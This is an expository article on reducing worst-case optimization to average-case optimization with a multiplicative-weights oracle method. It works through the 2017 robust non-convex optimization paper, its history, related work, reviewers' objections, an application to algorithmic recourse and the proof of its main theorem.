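# Worst-case optimization by reduction to average-case optimization, and its use in robust neural network training

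## Optimizing for the average and for the worst case

Worst-case optimization looks for a solution that does as well as possible on whichever of several objectives it handles worst. For example, a classifier might label images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Photographed digits may be rotated or on patterned backgrounds, and low-resolution images may have noisy pixels. The engineer knows these distortions and can apply each of them to the training images, but one classifier has to handle them all. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) used this example in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* to introduce a general method, which relies on the fact that minimizing a weighted average of several objectives is often routine. They proved that repeated calls to a solver for such averages yield a probability distribution over solutions whose guarantee on the worst objective is nearly as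 good as the solver's guarantee on averages.

### Definitions and an example

The solution space $X$ is the set of all solutions under consideration, for instance every setting of the parameters of a neural network with a fixed layout. There are $m$ objectives, or losses, $L_1, \dots, L_m$. Each gives a solution $x$ a score between 0 and 1, and lower is better. With digits, $L_i(x)$ could be the share of images that classifier $x$ misreads under distortion $i$. A weighted average of the objectives is $\sum_i w_i L_i(x)$, where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The worst-case loss of $x$ is the largest of its $m$ losses, $\max_i L_i(x)$. The smallest worst-case loss that any single solution achieves is the deterministic optimum

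$$\tau = \min_{x \in X} \max_i L_i(x).$$

Suppose the solution space holds just five classifiers, with these invented losses:

| Classifier | Background | Rotation | Pixel noise | Plain average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

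Classifier D has the lowest average, yet it misreads more than half of the noisy images. Classifier E is slightly worse on average and has a worst-case loss of 0.30, which is τ here. A, B and C are what comes out of solving each objective separately: each is the best classifier for one distortion and a bad one for the other two. Picking one of these specialists at random does not rescue them, since the expected loss on pixel noise is still about 0.48. (Specialists would be fine if something could detect the distortion and send each image to the right one. The problem assumes that nothing does.)

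D has the best plain average only because pixel noise gets a third of the weight. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, E averages 0.30, which is better than D's 0.325 and the specialists' averages. So a solver that optimizes averages can find the robust solution in this table if it is given the right weights.

An algorithm can also lower the average loss faster than the worst-case loss. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) includes synthetic regression problems in which most groups of data have moderately curved losses, while a few adversarial groups have one direction of extremely large curvature. On these problems, first-order methods, which follow the slope of the loss, lower the average efficiently but move slowly along the sharp directions that determine the worst group's loss.

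The difficulty of such problems depends largely on convexity. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at those points. On a convex set, every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get trapped in a worse local minimum. The loss of a neural network is not convex in the network's parameters, and a finite list of solutions is not a convex set.

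For non-convex problems, people often settle for approximate minimization, which means finding a solution whose loss is at most α times the smallest possible, for some α ≥ 1. In the worst-case version, the solution's worst-case loss must be at most ατ. Even this can be intractable. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Here "fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

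### The game between a learner and an adversary

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the other gains. Suppose a learner picks a solution $x$, an adversary picks an objective $i$, and the learner's loss is $L_i(x)$. If the learner moves first and the adversary sees the chosen solution, the loss is at least τ. A learner who moves second can tailor the solution to the objective, so the loss is never more than τ and is often much less.

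John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of play stops mattering once both players may randomize. If $P$ is a probability distribution over solutions and $w$ a probability distribution over objectives, and both players have finitely many options, then

$$\min_P \max_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\sum_i w_i L_i(x)\Big] \;=\; \max_w \min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\sum_i w_i L_i(x)\Big].$$

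The left side is the worst-case problem for a learner who may randomize, and its value is the randomized optimum τ\*, which is at most τ. On the right side, the adversary announces $w$ first, so the learner only has to minimize a weighted average, and some single solution does that as well as any mixture. Because the two sides are equal, a solver for weighted averages can help solve the worst-case problem. With finitely many objectives and bounded losses, the equality also holds for an infinite solution space, though the minimum may have to be replaced by an infimum.

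Under later versions of the theorem, the learner does not need to randomize if both players choose from compact convex sets and the payoff is continuous, convex in the minimizer's choice and concave in the maximizer's. The adversary's side always meets these conditions, since the weights form a convex set and the payoff is linear in them, but the learner's side may not. It does when the two objectives are $x^2$ and $(1-x)^2$ and $x$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The best worst case is then τ = 1/4, at $x = 1/2$. The equally weighted average has the same minimum at the same point, so one fixed solution is enough and minimizing the average finds it.

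If the points between the end points are removed, only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ remain. Each has loss 0 on one objective and 1 on the other, so τ rises to 1. But for any weights the adversary announces, one of the two points has an average loss of at most 1/2. No choice of weights closes this gap, because the solver can only return 0 or 1. Choosing between the two points by a fair coin toss does close it, because the expected loss is then 1/2 on both objectives. Randomizing restores the conditions of the theorem because distributions over solutions form a convex set even where the solutions do not, and expected loss is linear in the distribution. However, the bound now applies to the expected loss and not to the loss of the solution the coin selects.

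### Whether the worst case is the right target

A solution's worst-case loss depends only on the objective where it does worst. If that objective is mostly noise, or if no solution can do well on it, minimizing the worst-case loss sacrifices performance on the others for little gain. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) gave an example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. One data source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate the mean under squared loss, choosing between 0.3 and 0.6. These estimates have losses of 0.04 and 0.25 on the constant source, and 0.29 and 0.26 on the random source. Minimizing the worst-case loss therefore means choosing 0.6. But 0.25 of the loss on the random source is noise that no estimate can remove. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 reduces the loss on that source by only 0.03,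 while increasing it on the constant source by 0.21.

Agarwal and Zhang instead subtract from each loss the smallest loss that any available solution achieves on that objective, and minimize the largest of these excess losses. (They call the excess "regret", a word that has a different meaning in the theory of repeated games.) The estimate 0.3 then wins, with a largest excess of 0.03 against 0.21. They point out that this rule can also make odd choices. For example, if three solutions have losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) on two objectives, their largest excess losses are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so the new rule picks the second solution. The plain worst-case rule picks the third, which looks like the better choice because its loss is only 0.01 higher than the second's on one objective and 0.5 lower on the other.

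After subtracting a baseline, the problem is still a maximum over $m$ functions, and Agarwal and Zhang solve theirs with a two-player game and a solver for weighted averages, much as in the 2017 method. But a multiplicative approximation guarantee may no longer hold. A solver that comes within 10% of a best loss of 0.25 can miss by 0.025, and if the best possible excess loss is zero, no factor α allows for that error, because any multiple of zero is zero. Agarwal and Zhang also left open whether some method could handle many groups or larger datasets better. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports progress on that question, with a method that adapts to unknown noise levels that differ between data sources.

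The objection matters in practice for current language-model training. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate three expert models, for mathematics, code and instruction following. Their first scheduler shifted training effort towards the domain with the highest loss. When it used raw losses, all the effort eventually went to code, because code losses run on a larger scale. Instruction following got almost nothing, although it had slipped furthest from its own best level. Rescaling each loss by its starting level did not fix this. When the code loss spiked to about 30 times its usual level, code's share of training rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high after code had stopped being the worst domain. The worst domain changed 52 times in 145 training steps.

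Chen, Lin and colleagues kept the worst-case objective anyway. They redefined the loss as a domain's decline from its own best level, limited the influence of any single spike, and reduced the response to differences small enough to be noise. The resulting model ranked first on most of their benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the trouble came more from the values the maximum was taken over than from taking a maximum.

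Worst-case accuracy is also hard to measure. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines whether the same group remains the worst when the test set is resampled. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments grouped by the identities they mention, the group with the lowest accuracy stayed lowest in fewer than half of the resampled test sets. On two other datasets, it stayed lowest about nine times in ten. The lowest of several noisy accuracy estimates is also, on average, below the true lowest accuracy, so reported worst-case scores tend to be too low.

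Another objection is that the worst case may be too improbable to plan for. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that solutions with good average performance lack robustness, while those with good worst-case performance tend to be too conservative. As a compromise, they treat the conditions a predictor will meet as random draws and minimize a quantile of its loss, which is the smallest number $t$ that the loss does not exceed with probability at least $q$. Setting $q = 1$ gives the worst case, and $q = 0.5$ gives the median, which matches the average problem if the median and mean coincide.

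In the table of digit classifiers, with the three distortions equally likely and $q = 2/3$, classifier D has a quantile loss of 0.10 and E has 0.30. D is therefore better under the quantile objective, which ignores its loss on the noisy images. Whether that is sensible depends on how rare such images are and how much harm a misreading does. Estimating the quantile precisely also requires many sampled conditions, more than a list of three or four known distortions provides. The game above does not directly apply to a quantile because, unlike the worst-case loss, a quantile is not a maximum of weighted averages. The superquantile, the average of the losses in the tail beyond the quantile, is such a maximum, with a cap on the weight the adversary may put on each objective.

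The same tension arises in designing optimization algorithms. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) notes that algorithms with the best worst-case behaviour can do poorly on typical problems, while those tuned for average performance have no guarantee once the problems change. As a compromise, it proposes guarding against distributions of problems near the observed one, rather than every possible problem.

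### From Wald's rule to the 2017 method

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the rule of judging a decision by its worst outcome in 1939, when his first paper on decision problems proposed minimizing the maximum risk. With rewards in place of losses, the rule maximizes the minimum reward, hence the name "maximin". Opinions differ on how much Wald's idea owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper, according to a biography at the University of St Andrews. Wald's 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*, explicitly interpreted the statistician's problem as a zero-sum game in von Neumann's sense. Wald argued that it is not unreasonable for a statistician who doesn't know nature's choice to act as if nature wanted to maximize the loss, though he did not believe that it does.

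Wald called procedures that minimize some average risk "Bayes solutions" and those that minimize the largest risk "minimax solutions". He found that under fairly general conditions a minimax solution is also a Bayes solution. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Leonard Savage defined loss as the shortfall from the best act in each state of the world, the same subtraction that Agarwal and Zhang later proposed.

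Robust optimization, which looks for solutions that hold up for every value of an uncertain parameter within a given set, grew out of this work and became its own discipline in the 1970s. Machine learning researchers had already trained models against the worst of several convex losses when Chen, Lucier and colleagues dropped the convexity requirement. Their method requires only an exact or approximate solver for weighted averages of the losses.

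Chen, Lucier and colleagues changed their terminology between versions. The first, from July 2017, describes a reduction to "Bayesian optimization". A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, doubted that this matched the term's use in the literature and asked for an explanation or a different word. Another reviewer found the title misleading, arguing that the method leaves the difficulty of non-convexity to the solver. The published version kept the title but replaced "Bayesian optimization" with "stochastic optimization". Both terms refer here to minimizing the expected loss, a weighted average, when the objective is drawn at random from a known distribution. The older wording is close to Wald's "Bayes solutions". It is unrelated to what most people now mean by Bayesian optimization, a search method for functions that take a lot of time or resources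 to evaluate, which fits a statistical model to the points tried so far and uses that model to choose the next one.

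## The oracle that solves weighted averages of objectives

Computer scientists call a subroutine an "oracle" when an algorithm may use its answers without knowing how it finds them. The oracle that Chen, Lucier and colleagues assume receives weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ for the objectives and returns a solution $x^*$ from the solution space. It is α-approximate if, for every choice of weights,

$$\sum_i w_i L_i(x^*) \;\le\; \alpha \, \min_{x \in X} \sum_i w_i L_i(x).$$

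An exact solver has α = 1, and a larger α means a weaker guarantee. When the objectives are rewards, the returned solution's weighted average must be at least $1/\alpha$ of the best possible.

The inequality constrains only the weighted average. For the digit classifiers in the table, with equal weights, an exact oracle must return D despite its poor worst case, while an oracle with α = 1.2 may return E instead. The 2017 method therefore calls the oracle many times with different weights. Between calls, it needs only the $m$ losses of the returned solution. It uses no gradients, so the solutions can be discrete objects such as sets.

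### Multiplicative and additive error

The factor α makes the permitted error proportional to the best achievable loss. Suppose α = 1.1 and the weighted average is an error rate on 10,000 images. If the best possible rate is 0.4, the best classifier misreads 4,000 images and the oracle's may misread 4,400. If the best rate is 0.001, the best classifier misreads 10 images and the oracle's may misread 11. If the best rate is zero, the oracle's classifier may not misread any images, whatever the value of α, as with the excess losses above.

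Under an additive guarantee, the weighted average may exceed the best possible one by at most ε, whatever that best value is. With ε = 0.02 and a best rate of 0.001, the oracle's classifier may misread 210 images instead of 11. This guarantee is much easier to achieve, but it is weak when the best loss is far below ε. Because losses never exceed 1, an α-approximate oracle always has an additive error of at most α − 1. There is no fixed conversion in the other direction, because an additive error of ε corresponds to a factor of 1 + ε/(best loss), which grows without limit as the best loss approaches zero.

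The approximation factor also depends on whether the objectives are losses or rewards. A solver that gets 63% of the best reward gets about 0.62 when the best reward is 0.99. If the loss is one minus the reward, the same solver has a loss of about 0.38, nearly 38 times the lowest possible loss of 0.01. Chen, Lucier and colleagues state their results with multiplicative error, following the literature on approximation algorithms, and note that all of them also hold for additive error.

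### Why an average is often no harder than a single objective

A solver for one class of functions can handle weighted averages of those functions if the averages also belong to the class. This holds for linear functions, convex functions, and average losses over data. For example, if $L_i$ is a classifier's average loss on images with distortion $i$, the weighted sum of these losses is its average loss on a mixed dataset in which each image has distortion $i$ with probability $w_i$. A training program that accepts any dataset can therefore serve as the oracle without modification.

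An average of objectives can be hard to minimize even when each objective is easy to minimize alone. For example, suppose a logical formula is made of many clauses, such as "a is true or b is false", and let $L_i$ be 0 if an assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies clause $i$ and 1 otherwise. Minimizing any one of these losses is trivial. But an oracle that minimizes their average to within any finite factor α would have to satisfy all the clauses whenever that is possible, which is NP-hard. By contrast, an additive error of 1/8 is easy to achieve if every clause involves three different variables, because a random assignment violates one clause in eight on average.

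### A case where α is proved

Chen, Lucier and colleagues have one application in which a theorem supplies α. The task is to choose $k$ elements out of $n$, and a function $f$ gives each set of elements a reward. The function is monotone if adding an element never lowers the reward. It is submodular if it has diminishing returns, which means that an element adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set containing it:

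$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B) \quad \text{for } A \subseteq B \text{ and } e \notin B.$$

For example, the elements could be sites for radio masts and the reward the number of towns that receive a signal. A new mast adds less if other masts already cover some of its towns. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists other uses, including placing sensors, summarizing collections of documents and picking a small representative part of a training set. It also explains why a weighted average of submodular functions is submodular. A function on subsets of $n$ elements is a list of $2^n$ numbers, and submodularity is a set of linear inequalities on that list. Adding submodular functions, or multiplying them by non-negative weights, preserves the inequalities. The same operations preserve monotonicity.

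Krause and Golovin point out that the worst case of two submodular functions, their minimum, need not be submodular. Suppose that $f_1$ is 1 if a set contains element $a$ and 0 otherwise, and that $f_2$ does the same for $b$. Their minimum is 0 for $\{a\}$ and for $\{b\}$ but 1 for $\{a, b\}$, so adding $b$ to the empty set gains nothing, while adding it to $\{a\}$ gains 1. An algorithm that adds one element at a time based only on the minimum therefore gets no gain from adding either element first. Under the average of $f_1$ and $f_2$, adding either one first gains 1/2.

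Finding the best $k$ elements is NP-hard even for a single monotone submodular function, although, as *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) notes, *minimizing* a submodular function takes only polynomial time. The usual approach to maximization is a greedy algorithm, which starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the element that raises the weighted average most, until it has $k$ elements. Suppose there are 12 towns and money for two masts. Mast X reaches six towns, mast Y reaches the other six, and mast Z reaches four of X's towns and four of Y's. The greedy algorithm takes Z first, because it covers eight towns, and then gains only two more from X or Y. It therefore covers 10 towns, while X and Y together would cover all 12.

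George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that the loss from such early mistakes is limited. Let $F$ be the weighted average, with $F(\emptyset) = 0$, let $S^*$ be the best set of $k$ elements, and let $S_j$ be the greedy set after $j$ steps. Adding all of $S^*$ to $S_j$ would bring the reward to at least $F(S^*)$, because $F$ is monotone. By diminishing returns, the total gain from doing so is at most the sum of the gains from adding each of the $k$ elements to $S_j$ separately. None of those gains exceeds the gain of the greedy algorithm's next step. Therefore

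$$F(S^*) - F(S_j) \;\le\; k\,\big[F(S_{j+1}) - F(S_j)\big].$$

Each step closes at least a fraction $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the optimum. After $k$ steps the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k F(S^*)$, which is never more than $F(S^*)/e$, where $e$ is about 2.718. The greedy set therefore achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best reward. The bound is better for small $k$. With two masts it is 75%, and the greedy set in the example reached 83%. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless P = NP.

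All of this applies to any weighted average of monotone submodular rewards, so the greedy algorithm is an α-approximate oracle with α = e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. For the neural networks in the same paper, the oracle is stochastic gradient descent, which changes a network's parameters in small steps that lower its loss on a few examples at a time. Chen, Lucier and colleagues say that they have no guarantee on its performance. They assume that it comes within a factor α of the best expected loss for any distribution of images and any loss function, but they do not give a value for α. The worst-case guarantee for networks is therefore conditional on an unknown number, unlike the one for submodular rewards, which is a theorem about a concrete program.

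### Earlier oracles

Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues had already turned ordinary solvers into robust ones in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014), which studied convex problems whose constraints depend on uncertain parameters. Writing out the robust version of such a problem often produces a harder type of problem with slower solvers, so they reused the solver for the original one. Their oracle receives fixed values of the parameters and either returns a solution that violates each constraint by at most ε or correctly reports that no solution satisfies them all. After each call, an adversary shifts the parameters in a direction that pushes the latest solution toward violating the constraints. The average of all the returned solutions then violates no constraint by more than 2ε, whatever values the parameters take, and the number of calls grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

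Their first proof uses convexity in the solution only in its last line, to get from the average of the constraint values to the value at the average solution. Without that line, the proof still covers a solution drawn at random from those the oracle returned, which is in effect what the 2017 method does. The methods also differ in practice, because an oracle that only tests constraints needs a binary search over target values to minimize an objective. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) removes the search by switching to an oracle that optimizes, as the 2017 oracle also does.

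*Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) avoided assuming convexity before Chen, Lucier and colleagues, who do not cite it. Its setting is close to the digit example. Each input has at most $m$ known corrupted versions, and a learner who sees only the corrupted version must predict one of two labels. The oracle performs exact empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means that it takes labelled examples and returns the hypothesis from a finite class that makes the fewest errors on them. The algorithm outputs a mixture of such hypotheses.

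The adversary that Feige and colleagues consider is stronger than the one in the 2017 game, since it sees each input before choosing a corruption for it. On a training sample $S$ this allows up to $m^{|S|}$ combinations of corruptions. If each combination counted as a separate objective, the logarithm of the number of objectives would be $|S| \ln m$ instead of $\ln m$. Their bound for coming within ε of the best mixture on the sample is therefore $4|S| \ln m / \varepsilon^2$ rounds, while $2 \ln m / \varepsilon^2$ are enough in the 2017 method. With four corruptions, 1,000 training examples and ε = 0.1, that is about 550,000 rounds compared with 280. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) extended the analysis of their algorithm to infinite hypothesis classes with bounded VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The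 algorithm still requires an ERM oracle.

*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) takes the maximum over individual training examples. In each round, its learner takes one step on one sampled example, which requires far less computation than solving a weighted average. But the paper assumes a mistake bound, a constant $C$ that the learner's total loss never exceeds, whatever sequence of examples it receives. Over long sequences, this is possible only if the learner can eventually get everything right. None of the five digit classifiers could satisfy this assumption. If an adversary samples background, rotation and noise with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, each classifier's expected loss is at least 0.30 per round, so its total loss eventually exceeds any constant.

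Under that strong assumption, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler show that a number of predictors proportional to $\log(m)/\varepsilon$ is enough for the predictors' average loss to be below $\varepsilon$ on each of the $m$ training examples. In two-class problems, if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, a majority of the predictors is right on each example, so their majority vote makes no training errors.

The greedy algorithm would not qualify as an oracle in any of these three papers, because it is not exact, has no mistake bound, and can have an additive error as large as 0.37. The 2017 paper allows it by accepting oracles with any approximation factor α, and the worst-case guarantee has the same factor. The paper also allows any kind of solution and does not require one with a loss near zero.

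### The reviewers' objections

Reviewers for NIPS questioned how much of this was new. One wrote that the main theorem seemed "a standard argument" for converting a worst-case problem into an average one, familiar from proofs of the minimax theorem that use repeated play, and asked what key point of the proof they had missed. The same reviewer found the title misleading because the method leaves non-convexity to the solver, and thought only the discrete application was theoretically solid. However, they called the contribution solid, found no serious flaw in the proofs and expected wide applications. Another reviewer asked how the theorem differed from Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's, which also applies to general losses.

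Chen, Lucier and colleagues answered the second question in the published version. They added that Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's theorem covers cases with a small mistake bound, whereas their own applications need an approximate oracle with multiplicative error. In a new footnote, they acknowledge that the oracle framework resembles that of Ben-Tal and colleagues, apart from the type of error. They changed little about non-convexity. In both versions, they say that their goal is not to optimize a non-convex function and that the oracle abstracts whatever guarantees exist for doing so, which concedes the reviewer's point about the oracle.

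Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's main theorem does not assume convexity, and their learner takes single steps on sampled examples, so it is not an exact solver for weighted averages. The published version also still describes their work, not quite accurately, as training against convex losses and as a special case of the new result. The reviewer was also right that the argument is standard, since Feige and colleagues had based theirs on 1999 work by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. The 2017 paper's contribution is mainly the generality of the oracle, along with its applications and a proof that finding a single robust solution can be NP-hard.

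### A use from 2026

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) applies the framework to algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what they could change to reverse a decision, such as the refusal of a loan. A lender may have several models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals, so advice that works for one model can fail for another. A solution is a changed set of personal details that the applicant could reach within a given limit on effort. There is one objective for each model, and its value is lower when the model scores the changed details more favourably.

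Jabbari assumes an oracle with additive error, which may differ from call to call. Additive error suits a problem where the best loss can be close to zero. With $n$ models and losses between 0 and $B$, the worst expected loss of a random draw from the solutions of $T$ rounds exceeds the best that any mixture can achieve by at most $2B\sqrt{\ln n / T}$ plus the oracle's *average* error. Because the bound uses the average, a few bad calls have a limited effect.

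Certifying the error of a call requires a lower bound on the best possible weighted average, because the error is at most the returned solution's loss minus that bound. For logistic regression models with the logistic loss, the weighted problem is convex and such bounds are available. For decision trees, Jabbari encodes the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for these programs return a lower bound even when they run out of time, so a one-second search gives a valid, though possibly loose, error bound. In one test with 12 trees and data on Polish companies, 88.5% of the recommendations satisfied every tree after 100 rounds, but none had reached the target for the certified gap.

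For neural networks, Jabbari uses a local search, which can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The search gives no lower bound, so the theorem does not apply and the method's performance can only be measured by experiment. On German credit data with 24 logistic regression models, the algorithm found a change that all the models accepted for 57.1% of applicants, and such a change existed for 57.2%. With 24 networks and the same budget, it succeeded for 46.0%. Separate solvers could establish only that the true share was between 46.0% and 67.0%, so the algorithm may have found a change for every applicant who had one, or missed nearly a third of them.

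## How repeated calls to the oracle give a worst-case guarantee

Chen, Lucier and colleagues use the oracle to play the game between learner and adversary for a fixed number of rounds, $T$. In each round the adversary announces weights on the $m$ objectives, and the learner replies with whatever solution the oracle returns for those weights. Their Algorithm 1 has four steps:

1. Give every objective the weight $1/m$.
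2. Call the oracle with the current weights. Record the solution $x_t$ that it returns and the $m$ losses of that solution.
3. Add these losses to a running total for each objective and recompute the weights from the totals. Go back to step 2 until there have been $T$ calls.
4. Output the uniform distribution over $x_1, \dots, x_T$.

The weight of objective $i$ in round $t$ is

$$w_t[i] = \frac{\exp\big(\eta \sum_{s<t} L_i(x_s)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\eta \sum_{s<t} L_j(x_s)\big)},$$

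where η > 0 is the step size and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. Before this rescaling, a loss of $L$ in one round multiplies an objective's weight by $e^{\eta L}$, hence the name "multiplicative weights". Objectives on which the earlier solutions did badly count for more in the next call. If η is small, the weights change slowly. If it is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the objective with the highest total.

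The oracle may return the same solution more than once. A solution that it returns in 30 of 50 rounds has probability 0.6 in the output.

### A run with three solutions

Suppose there are two objectives and three solutions, with losses of (0, 1) for $a$, (1, 0) for $b$ and (0.6, 0.6) for $c$. The deterministic optimum τ is then 0.6, which $c$ achieves. Let $T = 50$ and $\eta = \sqrt{\ln m/(2T)} \approx 0.083$, the step size in the paper's main theorem. With an exact oracle, the first four rounds could go like this:

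| Round | Totals before the round | Weights | Weighted loss of a | Weighted loss of b | Weighted loss of c | Oracle returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 | a (tie) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.479, 0.521) | 0.521 | 0.479 | 0.600 | b |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 | b (tie) |
| 4 | (2, 1) | (0.521, 0.479) | 0.479 | 0.521 | 0.600 | a |

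Whichever solution the oracle picks in a tie, the weights shift towards the objective on which that solution fails, so the next call returns the other one. After any even number of rounds, the oracle has therefore returned $a$ and $b$ equally often. The output after 50 rounds is $a$ or $b$ with equal probability, so the expected loss is 0.5 on both objectives.

The oracle never returns $c$, although $c$ is the only solution that does reasonably well on both objectives. The weighted loss of $c$ is 0.6 for any weights, while the better of $a$ and $b$ always has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. The output still has a lower worst expected loss than τ, because the coin toss between $a$ and $b$ has a lower expected loss than $c$ on each objective. But the last solution of the run can't replace the whole distribution, since $a$ and $b$ each have a worst-case loss of 1.

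An oracle with α = 1.2 may instead return $c$ in every round. In round 1 the best weighted loss is 0.5, so the oracle may return any solution with a weighted loss of up to 0.6, including $c$. Choosing $c$ adds 0.6 to both totals, so the weights stay equal and the oracle may choose $c$ again. The output is then $c$ alone, with a worst-case loss of 0.6. This is exactly 1.2 times the loss of the coin toss, so no analysis could prove a factor better than α relative to the best distribution.

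The same oracle could instead return $a$ whenever its guarantee permits. After three rounds of $a$, the weight of objective 2 is 0.562, and so is the weighted loss of $a$. This is more than 1.2 times the 0.438 of $b$, so the oracle has to return $b$. It then alternates between the two, and after 50 rounds it has returned $a$ 26 times and $b$ 24 times. The worst expected loss is 0.52, so the changing weights have almost cancelled the oracle's bias.

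### The proof

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the output distribution $P$ of Algorithm 1 with the step size $\eta = \sqrt{\ln m/(2T)}$:

$$\max_i \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[L_i(x)] \;\le\; \alpha\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{T}}.$$

The proof compares both sides with the average weighted loss during the run,

$$V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_i w_t[i]\, L_i(x_t).$$

The oracle's promise gives an upper bound on $V$. Let $x^\circ$ be a solution whose worst-case loss is τ. None of its losses exceeds τ, so neither does any weighted average of them. The best solution for the weights $w_t$ does at least as well as $x^\circ$, and the oracle's solution costs at most α times as much as the best one. Therefore

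$$\sum_i w_t[i]\, L_i(x_t) \;\le\; \alpha \min_{x} \sum_i w_t[i]\, L_i(x) \;\le\; \alpha \sum_i w_t[i]\, L_i(x^\circ) \;\le\; \alpha\tau$$

in every round, and averaging over the rounds gives $V \le \alpha\tau$.

The next step uses the adversary's regret. The adversary wants a high loss and collects $V$ per round on average. With all the weight on the best single objective in hindsight, it would have collected $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L_i(x_t)$. The regret $R$ is the difference:

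$$R = \max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_i(x_t) - V.$$

Multiplicative weights keep $R$ below a bound $\varepsilon(T)$ that shrinks as $T$ grows. The paper uses $\varepsilon(T) = \sqrt{2 \ln m / T}$.

Finally, $P$ is uniform over $x_1, \dots, x_T$, so its expected loss on objective $i$ is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t L_i(x_t)$. Hence

$$\max_i \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[L_i(x)] = V + R \le \alpha\tau + \varepsilon(T),$$

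which completes the proof. Convexity plays no part in it. The solution space enters only through the oracle's promise, and the regret bound concerns only the $m$ numbers that the adversary sees in each round.

In the run with the exact oracle, $V$ is the average of 0.500 and 0.479, or about 0.490, and the regret $R$ is about 0.010. Their sum is the actual worst expected loss, 0.5, whereas the theorem guarantees only that this loss is at most 0.6 + 0.167 = 0.767. Anyone who runs the algorithm can compute $R$ from the recorded weights and losses. Since $V \le \alpha\tau$ always holds, this measured regret can replace $\varepsilon(T)$ in the guarantee, and it may be much smaller.

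Part of the gap comes from comparing the output with the best single solution. The argument also works if $x^\circ$ is a distribution over solutions, because for fixed weights some single solution does at least as well as any distribution. In an appendix, Chen, Lucier and colleagues therefore replace τ with the randomized optimum τ\*, which is 0.5 in the example and lowers the guarantee to 0.667.

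With an exact oracle, the same steps prove von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games. In each round, the learner's weighted loss is at most $\max_w \min_x \sum_i w_i L_i(x)$, the value of the game when the adversary moves first. The worst expected loss of $P$ exceeds this value by at most $\varepsilon(T)$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows. So a learner who moves first and randomizes does no worse in the limit than one who moves second. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) derives a simple proof of the theorem from an analysis of multiplicative weights in repeated games, and also gives a method for solving games approximately.

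### Bounding the regret

Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, bound the regret by tracking the sum of the weights before rescaling,

$$\Phi_t = \sum_i \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s \le t} L_i(x_s)\Big).$$

This sum starts at $\Phi_0 = m$, and in round $t$ it grows by the factor

$$\frac{\Phi_t}{\Phi_{t-1}} = \sum_i w_t[i]\, e^{\eta L_i(x_t)}.$$

The right side is the mean of $e^{\eta Z}$, where $Z$ is the loss of $x_t$ on an objective drawn at random with probabilities $w_t$. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this mean is at most $e^{\eta\mu + \eta^2/8}$ for any random number $Z$ between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$. Here $\mu$ is the weighted loss in round $t$. Multiplying the factors for all $T$ rounds and taking logarithms gives

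$$\ln \Phi_T \le \ln m + \eta T V + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

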